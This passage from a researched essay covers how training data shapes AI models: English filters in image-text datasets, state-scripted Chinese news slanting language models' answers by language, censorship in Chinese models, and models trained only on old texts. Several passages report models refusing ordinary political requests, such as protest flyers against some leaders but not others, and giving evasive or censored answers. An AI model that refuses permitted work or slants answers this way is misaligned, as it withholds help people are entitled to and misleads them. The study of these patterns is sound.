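The filter used ImageNet's training pictures, and the organisers had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the pool, so this wasn't cheating. But many of ImageNet's pictures are American, so a photograph of a kitchen in Ohio is more likely to resemble one of them than a photograph of a kitchen in rural Bangladesh is. The Bangladeshi photograph would also need an English caption to be kept. Filtering by CLIP's ratings carries a related risk. In the University of Michigan's *Biases in large image-text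 AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives* (2023), doctoral student Joan Nwatu warns that software meant to catch mislabelled pictures could instead remove pictures from poorer households or minority groups.

ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the average over all 38 tasks, so an entrant could aim for ImageNet and expect the average to rise too. The correlation is this high partly because six of the other tasks are variations on ImageNet. Only two tasks, Dollar Street and GeoDE, test whether a model recognises everyday objects across incomes and world regions. DataComp scores them by accuracy for the worst-served income group or region, but each makes up only one thirty-eighth of the average. A filter that lowered accuracy for the poorest households by five points would therefore reduce the average by only 0.13 points.

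Gadre and colleagues themselves found that, on Dollar Street, their models with higher average accuracy also had a larger gap between the worst-served income group and the rest. They found no such trend on GeoDE.

### The same collection with and without the English filter

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran a controlled comparison of three training sets made from WebLI, Google's private collection of captioned web pictures. The first set kept only pictures with English captions, the second kept every language, and the third was the second with all its captions machine-translated into English. The researchers trained three models on each set, using different random seeds to see how much the scores varied by chance. Every model processed 10 billion picture-caption pairs in training.

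The study used four tests with pictures from many countries. Dollar Street has photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries, along with each household's monthly income. GeoDE has about 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken by paid contributors in six world regions. A third test has 1,542 pictures of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose both the concepts and the pictures.

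| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding the picture | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

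The English-only model did best on all three Western-centred measures and worst on the other four. It tended to mistake landmarks in other regions for Western ones, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal.

The evidence for removing the filter and translating the captions is stronger than the evidence for removing the filter alone, though the paper's title suggests that removing it is enough. Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were 0.3 and 0.2 points, within the margin of error. With translation, the gains on all four tests were statistically significant, though only the gain on landmarks was large.

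On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% from those with more than about $2,000, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on global, translated data cut the gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy fell for North America and Europe and rose elsewhere, including Africa and South America. On MaRVL, the translated data helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but made little difference to the Tamil and Swahili ones.

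Pouget and colleagues also tested whether the models' image encoders had learned to tell countries apart. They trained a simple classifier on up to 25 labelled GeoDE photographs from each country, then used it to identify where other photographs came from. It was right 23.2% of the time using the English-only model's image features, 37.1% using the multilingual model's and 36.5% using the translated model's. The untranslated data did as well as the translated data on this test, which uses no captions.

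### Why the two sets of tests disagree

All the models had the same training budget, so every image with a Persian or Portuguese caption replaced one with an English caption. Images with English captions come disproportionately from the places where ImageNet's and COCO's pictures were taken, so training on more of them improves scores on those benchmarks. A photograph of the Milad Tower in Tehran is more likely to have a Persian caption, in which case the English filter removes it.

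Language also affects the scores, because the category names in these tests are in English, and a model whose training is spread over many languages has had less practice with those names. The translated set roughly separates this effect from that of the pictures. The ImageNet score fell 3.6 points when the training data changed from English-only to multilingual. Translating the captions recovered 1.4 points, so most of the loss came from the change of pictures (or from translation errors).

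A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would keep the English filter because it improved every score on those two benchmarks. Pouget and colleagues found that the scores of more than 40 models moved in opposite directions on the two kinds of test. The pattern also held after a quality filter removed about 60% of the pairs, although the difference on GeoDE shrank to 0.04 points.

Quality filters can reintroduce a preference for English even when a developer sets no language rule, because the model that rates the image-caption pairs may itself have learned mostly from English. To address this, *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated every caption in DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs into English before filtering, so that a picture from a Korean website was judged on the same terms as one from an American website.

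### Global data first, English last

As a remedy, Pouget and colleagues propose pretraining on the translated version of the global data and then fine-tuning on the English data. They also tried the reverse order, and mixtures of the two datasets throughout training.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global for five-sixths of training, then English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
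| English for five-sixths of training, then global | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part global | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixed throughout, half and half | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Finishing training on English data brought the ImageNet score back to that of the English-only model, but the landmark gain from global data fell from 5.6 points to 2.1, or about 32 of the test's 1,542 pictures. When English data took up the last two-thirds of training, only about half a point of the gain remained. These appear to be single runs, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied by about a point, so the smallest gains may be chance.

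The remedy can give a developer a model with the full ImageNet score and slightly better knowledge of the world's landmarks. The half-and-half mixture seems a better compromise, since it kept about 80% of the landmark gain and lost 0.7 points on ImageNet, but it is more expensive. Fine-tuning an existing global model costs a twelfth as much as training a new one on the mixture.

### Does the trade-off persist at larger scale?

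Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, tested this with public web data in more than 300 languages, without translation. Their method first identifies the language of a caption, then looks for words from a list of concepts compiled from that language's Wikipedia and dictionaries. A single list for all languages would cause confusion, since "mit" is a university in English and the word for "with" in German. To stop common concepts from crowding out rare ones, the method thins out their captions:

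chance of keeping a pair = threshold ÷ number of captions that mention the concept

If the threshold is 170,000 and 1.7 million captions mention dogs, each of those captions has a one in ten chance of being kept for that word. Pairs that mention a rare concept always stay. The threshold differs by language so that rare concepts make up the same share of matches in every language. In a small model, using a single list for all languages cut ImageNet accuracy from 67.5% to 62.1%, while separate lists and thresholds raised it to 64.7%.

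The main experiment used larger models. These are the results for the largest, known as ViT-H/14:

| Training data | Pairs seen (billions) | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 13 | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| Worldwide | 29 | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |
| Non-English | 17 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |

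With the same number of pairs, worldwide data still lowered the ImageNet score by 0.9 points, though it raised the landmark score by 13 points. The ImageNet score improved only when the researchers increased the number of pairs 2.3-fold, so that the model saw as many English pairs as before plus the non-English ones. The improvement also depended on model size. In ViT-L/14, the next smaller model, worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8% even with the longer training.

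Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data help each other once the model and its training are large enough. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't include an English-only model trained on 29 billion pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. A developer who has a fixed budget or needs a small model for a phone still faces a trade-off between the two.

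Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared collections of one, ten and 100 billion image-text pairs in all languages. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller collections saw the same pairs repeatedly. Going from ten to 100 billion distinct pairs significantly improved results on cultural tests but not on Western-centred ones. Most of the cultural gain came from tests of guessing where a picture was taken. For the largest model, accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, while accuracy at naming the object in it rose from 51.4% to 52.6%. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

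The income gap did not close either. Trained on 100 billion distinct image-text pairs, the largest model recognised 34.1% of items from the poorest households and 66.1% from the richest, about the same gap as with one billion pairs. Wang and colleagues report that more training data reduces disparities overall, but on Dollar Street the reduction was clear only in their smallest model.

Even at this scale, when the team used CLIP to filter the data down to five billion English pairs, the resulting model did better on Western-centred tests but worse on cultural ones. Changing the proportions of languages was more promising. Bengali made up 0.11% of the collection, and seven such languages together made up 0.8%. Raising each to 1% made the model better at matching pictures with captions in those languages and slightly worse in the more common ones.

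Not all developers have moved toward worldwide data. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe a more diverse data mixture than the original SigLIP's, with measures against bias, and report much better multilingual understanding. According to Chuang and colleagues, 90% of that mixture is English. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, SigLIP 2 scored higher than MetaCLIP 2 on ImageNet (83.2% to 81.3%) but lower on landmarks (48.5% to 69.0%). The two models also differ in design and training, so the data may not fully explain these differences in scores. Xia and Liu (2026) still use SigLIP 2 as their example of the frontier in *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, a September 2026 presentation for a Georgia Tech course.

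### What a photograph of a stove can measure

Dollar Street samples the world's homes better than ImageNet does, but ImageNet's categories still affect the score. The full collection has 38,479 pictures of 289 kinds of item. Pouget and colleagues used only the 96 kinds they could match to an ImageNet category, which left 21,536 pictures. The test therefore excludes any utensil or other item without a match, and such items are the most likely to be distinctive to a place.

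This may be why Dollar Street scores barely change when models are trained on worldwide data. In the MetaCLIP 2 experiment, switching from English to worldwide pairs left the Dollar Street score at 37.2% while the landmark score rose by 13 points, and the model with no English pairs scored lowest of all. The models may have learned little about homes from the new pictures, or the test may mostly measure how well a model has learned the English names of ImageNet's categories. Dollar Street scores also differ widely between studies, so only comparisons within one study are reliable. On GeoDE, models already score above 90% and have little room to improve.

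Income is also a weak proxy for culture. Two poor families in different countries may cook on similar stoves, while a rich and a poor family in the same city use different ones. A model that recognises a poor family's stove is worth having because it is more useful to that family, but it may still lack any information about what they cook or who eats first.

The landmark test responds most strongly, but it is open to the same criticism as factual questions about culture, which critics say test trivia. A model can name the Milad Tower without being able to identify anything else about Tehran. A model guessing which country a photograph shows might rely on plug sockets or road markings.

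Multilingual tests are not a substitute for tests of cultural diversity. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. Yet Pouget and colleagues' three kinds of model did not differ significantly on it when the captions were in English. Most of the pictures from non-Western countries seemed to the researchers to be tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars. The researchers acknowledge that they do not define cultural diversity precisely and mainly compare countries, regions and income groups.

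CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages about pictures, could test more than object naming because it asks about whole scenes. MetaCLIP 2 answered 57.4% of the questions correctly when they were in the local language. Chuang and colleagues list no CVQA score for the English-only version, so the effect of the worldwide data on this test is unknown.

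## State-controlled news in training data

A government that controls the press affects which pages people write, and therefore which pages filters have to choose from, so it can change a model's training data without any contact with the company that trains the model. State outlets also often publish for free, while independent newspapers are making their articles harder to collect. Some, such as the *New York Times*, have sued to keep their articles out of training data.

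In May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues published six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, five on China and one on 37 other countries. For the studies on China, they used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

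### Government wording on the Chinese web

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open training dataset in 167 languages that draws on Common Crawl. They counted a web page as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of these articles. Two assistants read a sample of page-article pairs just above the threshold. One attributed the overlap to copying in 86% of the pairs, and the other in 95%.

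Of the 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. The share was higher among pages about politics, ranging from 3.3% to 24% for pages that named particular leaders or institutions, such as Mao Zedong or the National People's Congress. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. This comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to one.

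Blocking state websites would not remove most of this material. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, although the researchers' list of such sites is probably incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machinery maker. Most matching pages share only a few passages with a state article, which Waight and colleagues think is mainly because standard political phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. Removing duplicate pages is not enough either, since CulturaX contains these matches even though its developers had already removed duplicates.

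OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its continuation closely matched the remaining ten. Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. This comparison is demanding because the web phrases include legal disclaimers that many sites repeat word for word.

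A model that completes a phrase from an article was not necessarily trained on that article. Some of the state phrases are stock formulas about following Xi Jinping's thought, which a model could have learned from a speech or a company notice. The researchers also found memorised text when they tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

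### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. Training on any Chinese text might make the model more favourable to China's government, so they trained separate versions on three kinds of text rather than on scripted news alone. The table shows how each version answered one question, in Chinese, after training on 64,000 documents.

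| Extra training text | What it shares with the scripted news | Is China an autocracy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text from CulturaX, without state-coordinated media | Language and article length | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | Language, article length, topics and dates | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
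| Scripted news | | No, it is a democracy |

The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents and trained all the copies to follow instructions, using the same English-language data. They asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the base model, which had only the instruction training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the retrained model's answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted documents, it chose that model's answer almost 80% of the time.

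Scripted news, other state news and general Chinese web text all made the model more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. The increase from web text suggests that part of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general, including how censorship has shaped it. Scripted news and other state news covered similar topics in the same years, so the difference between their effects most likely comes from how the government's scripts treat those topics. This difference probably understates the full influence of state control, because the other news was also state-controlled.

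This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, but it does not reproduce how companies train their models. Commercial models are trained on state news mixed in with trillions of words of other text. Llama was trained on it last, just before the instruction training, and models tend to retain recent material better. The win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The margins of error cover differences between questions but not between repeated training runs, though Waight and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

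The training also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These writing systems share progressively fewer characters with Simplified Chinese, the mainland script. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of news, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

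### The same question in Chinese and English

To test this prediction, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether a leader is a dictator and whether a parliament is a rubber stamp. They paired the answers and translated one in each pair into the other's language, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which prompt had produced which.

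For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The answer to the Chinese prompt was clearly more favourable for some of these other questions and clearly less favourable for others.

The researchers extended the test to more systems, using language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, which could have introduced errors, but correcting the scores with a sample of human ratings made little difference. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese. Answers about Britain and the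 United States showed no clear pattern.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, because their own questions might have been unusual. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model was more favourable in Chinese.

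Only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat open with a request about Chinese politics, as estimated from the researchers' figures for a hand-checked sample. Nearly half of those requests are for writing, such as a school essay or a work document, so the slant could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the press is responsible, similar gaps should appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, since their media would then supply much of the text in that language. This rule excluded widely shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish and left 37 countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan.

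The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about 134 questions on each country, in both English and the national language. They then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

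This result is correlational. The researchers did not change any country's media or any model's training data, and countries with a controlled press also differ from other countries in wealth, politics and the amount of text they put online. A model that is weak in Tajik, for example, might give short, bland answers that a judge rates as favourable.

One of their checks makes it less likely that answers seemed favourable because of weak language skills. They asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If weak language skills were the cause, answers about the United States should have become more favourable too, but they generally did not. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The main pattern also held with other measures of media freedom, and with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language.

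### Could the models just reflect public opinion?

Text in a language may just reflect what its speakers think. If people who write in Chinese have a higher opinion of China's government than people who write in English do, a model would learn that difference even if the government had never scripted an article.

The Llama experiment is the best evidence that public opinion cannot be the whole explanation, since scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news on the same topics. But the experiment does not show how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media. General web text also had an effect, which would be expected if public opinion explained the gap.

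The results from free countries are evidence against simple patriotism as the explanation, because patriotism should make models more favourable to every country in its own language. They do not rule out a broader effect of public opinion, because people with a free press may criticise their governments more in what they write. In value surveys, though, switching to the local language brought models' answers only slightly closer to local opinion, or not at all, so a model's answers in a language are a poor guide to what speakers of that language think.

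Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, wrote the same Chinese prompts in Simplified and Traditional characters to remove differences between languages. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, the Simplified answer mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while the Traditional answer described camps, surveillance and genocide. They also trained a classifier to recognise text that had passed through Chinese censorship, and found evidence of what they call censorship bias in every model they tested.

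The prompts differed only in their characters, so grammar and translation cannot explain these differences. Public opinion could explain them, since people in Taiwan and Hong Kong may well view Beijing differently from people on the mainland.

The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. State media exists partly to change what people think, and censorship limits what they can publish, so government influence shapes ordinary Chinese web text too. Training large models from scratch on different mixes of data would be a cleaner test, but Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive. They accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. State media probably contributes to the gap between languages in commercial models, but nobody yet knows how much.

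### The gap in newer models

By the time the paper appeared, companies had effectively retired the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated several studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

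The international pattern also held. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language. This figure covers 38 countries because it includes China.

The new tests leave out any question that a model refused in either language. Under the original rules, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a model could appear less favourable in the language in which it refused. The change matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 23.8% and 22.5% of the questions in the *Model Audit*, because their results now cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

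A gap between a model's answers in two languages can reveal a slant, but a small gap doesn't show that the model has none. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase from state media. When *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

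Messing also reports that newer models have memorised much more state-coordinated text. Some of this increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them longer replies, and accepted a match anywhere in the reply. The older models were not given this instruction and had a shorter reply limit, so they had fewer chances to produce a match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model is safer, and newer models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

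### Control by the developer

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence these models. Developers in China, by contrast, face direct political control. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules that took effect in August 2023, under which generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overturn the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and the internet regulator checks how models answer sensitive questions.

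Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, was a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A weak model could make such a mistake without any censorship. BaiChuan's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 8%, no worse than that of the American models, while DeepSeek's was about 22%.

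Training data alone is unlikely to explain the refusals. If it did, refusals should depend mostly on the language of the question. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general reluctance to answer does not fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect, though its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

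The suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989 is one of the most sensitive topics. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), some Chinese models refuse to answer even a plain question about what happened there. Whether a model answers can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese.

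Models from the same developer can also differ in what they censor. Fortune (2025) found that a small, downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 would answer questions about the Tiananmen massacre. It refused to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, but answered the same question about Donald Trump. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that the full R1 censored, and found that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of them. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected prompts that R1 censored. Even so, it suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training rather than from the text it shared with V3.

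Counting refusals can miss much of the censorship in a model's answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested Chinese and American models and found that non-compliance other than refusal made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Reporters Without Borders gives an example in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Its testers asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. The replies were nearly identical, praising China's "independent judiciary" without naming her.

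A model's caution about China may reflect caution about politics in general rather than censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared 19 models' compliance on ordinary political claims and on 50 factual claims critical of China, including one about the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points from the ordinary claims to those about China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the claims about China (83%) than on the ordinary ones (70%), so its caution applied to politics in general.

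American models can also apply another country's speech restrictions without an order from that country's government. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten models, most of them American, for political criticism of leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer countries.

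Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid this behaviour. The refusals probably result both from what the models have learned about foreign laws and from developers training them to be cautious, but the test cannot separate these causes.

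### What retraining changed in R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which let other companies retrain it. In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a version named after the year of American independence. According to its model card, Perplexity trained the model further to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and language models as judges, and presented it as fully "uncensored" with its reasoning ability intact.

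An independent test gave a less favourable result. A developer known as xlr8harder put 50 requests critical of the Chinese government to several models in English and Chinese, including a request for an essay about censorship under China's Great Firewall. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 still refused many of the requests in Chinese. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 complied with most requests in English but only about half in Chinese. The American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English.

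Fifty requests from one tester are limited evidence, and they don't show why the refusals persisted. The retraining may have carried over poorly from English to Chinese, or Perplexity's examples may have missed some topics. But the test shows that removing refusals in one language doesn't guarantee their removal in another. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from several such projects that R1's censorship is a substantial part of what the model learned, and that developers can only partially edit it.

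Retraining a model to answer forbidden questions also addresses only part of its political slant. Waight and colleagues found that the original R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions about the country. A retrained version could answer every question about Tiananmen and still describe China's parliament in the government's terms, a bias that a test counting only refusals would not detect.

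## Language models trained only on old texts

Adding scripted Chinese news to Llama changed its answers, but the model kept everything it had already learned from the web. In the past two years, several teams have gone further and trained language models from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, so that a model's only information about women, empires or railways is what people wrote at the time. If the choice of training data changes a model's perspective, the change should be largest in these models.

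### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest language model they know of that was trained only on old texts. Released in April 2026, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team stopped at 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

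They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, the filtered web collection, with the same design and computing power, so the two models differ only in their training text. The twin did better on standard knowledge tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. The two models scored about the same on basic language understanding and numeracy.

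In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Books in Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of those tokens. Ranke-4B, from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens. Their training data ends at different dates from 1913 to 1946, so a historian could compare a model whose data ends before the First World War with one whose data ends after the Second. Luo and colleagues did not test Ranke-4B, so it is hard to say how it compares with the models they tested.

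### Surprise, in bits per byte

To check whether a model really stops at its cutoff, researchers measure how improbable it finds descriptions of dated events. They call this improbability surprise:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is about one letter of English. Each extra bit means the model assigned the text half the probability. Dividing by length in bytes makes it fair to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

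Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured each model's surprise at the description and the year. These are the results before any chat training:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
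| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |

For a 60-letter description, talkie's average surprise rises from about 68 bits to 96, which makes the later description about 270 million times less probable. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise over the centuries, so the increase doesn't come from recent events being harder to describe. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

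Some of the rise comes from unfamiliar words. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918 and tested them on 14 words or phrases from that period and 14 from later. The largest model needed 0.886 bits per byte for the period terms and 3.947 for the later ones. Bielik, a modern Polish model, needed 1.390 for the period terms and 1.263 for the later ones. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the old-text model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

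Surprise does not rise exactly at the cutoff, and a Chinese model helps to explain why. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. Liu measured the model's surprise at a year-by-year history compiled between 1914 and 1927, then divided it by a modern model's surprise to account for passages that are difficult for any model. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four modern general-purpose models, the figure was about 1.00.

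The increase had already begun before 1840, because the court chronicles that made up most of the recent training text ended in 1820. Liu then trained smaller models that differed only in their training text. Adding later court records reduced the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The measure therefore reflects how much training text covers each year, and that coverage may not match the model's labeled cutoff date.

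### Text from after the cutoff

Temporal leakage occurs when text from after a model's cutoff date enters its training data. Talkie's training data should contain nothing about Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, after the cutoff. But when its makers asked the model who was president in 1936, its answer named Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, with some wrong dates. The model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

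Later text can leak into the training data when a library catalogue has the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to series that the catalogue dated by their first volume. TypewriterLM probably learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version gave details of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

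Books are harder to date when they have no publication date, as in the open collections of classical Chinese. Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting collection had very little writing from after 1644, but it included some from the twentieth century. Liu then used a modern language model to re-date the books, but at least four late works remained, along with 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic.

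To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 of the events. For events after the cutoff, no model gave both the right year and another correct detail more than 0.1% of the time. When any correct detail was enough, the highest rate was 0.9%. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the models also failed to recall events from before the cutoff that they should have learned about. Under the stricter rule, the chat version of talkie recalled 34.5% of these earlier events, and the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions recalled 6.2%.

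The test also covers only events. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could leak in too and would be hard to detect. A 1950s preface to a Victorian novel could express that decade's views on women without mentioning anything that happened after 1913.

### What bad scans do

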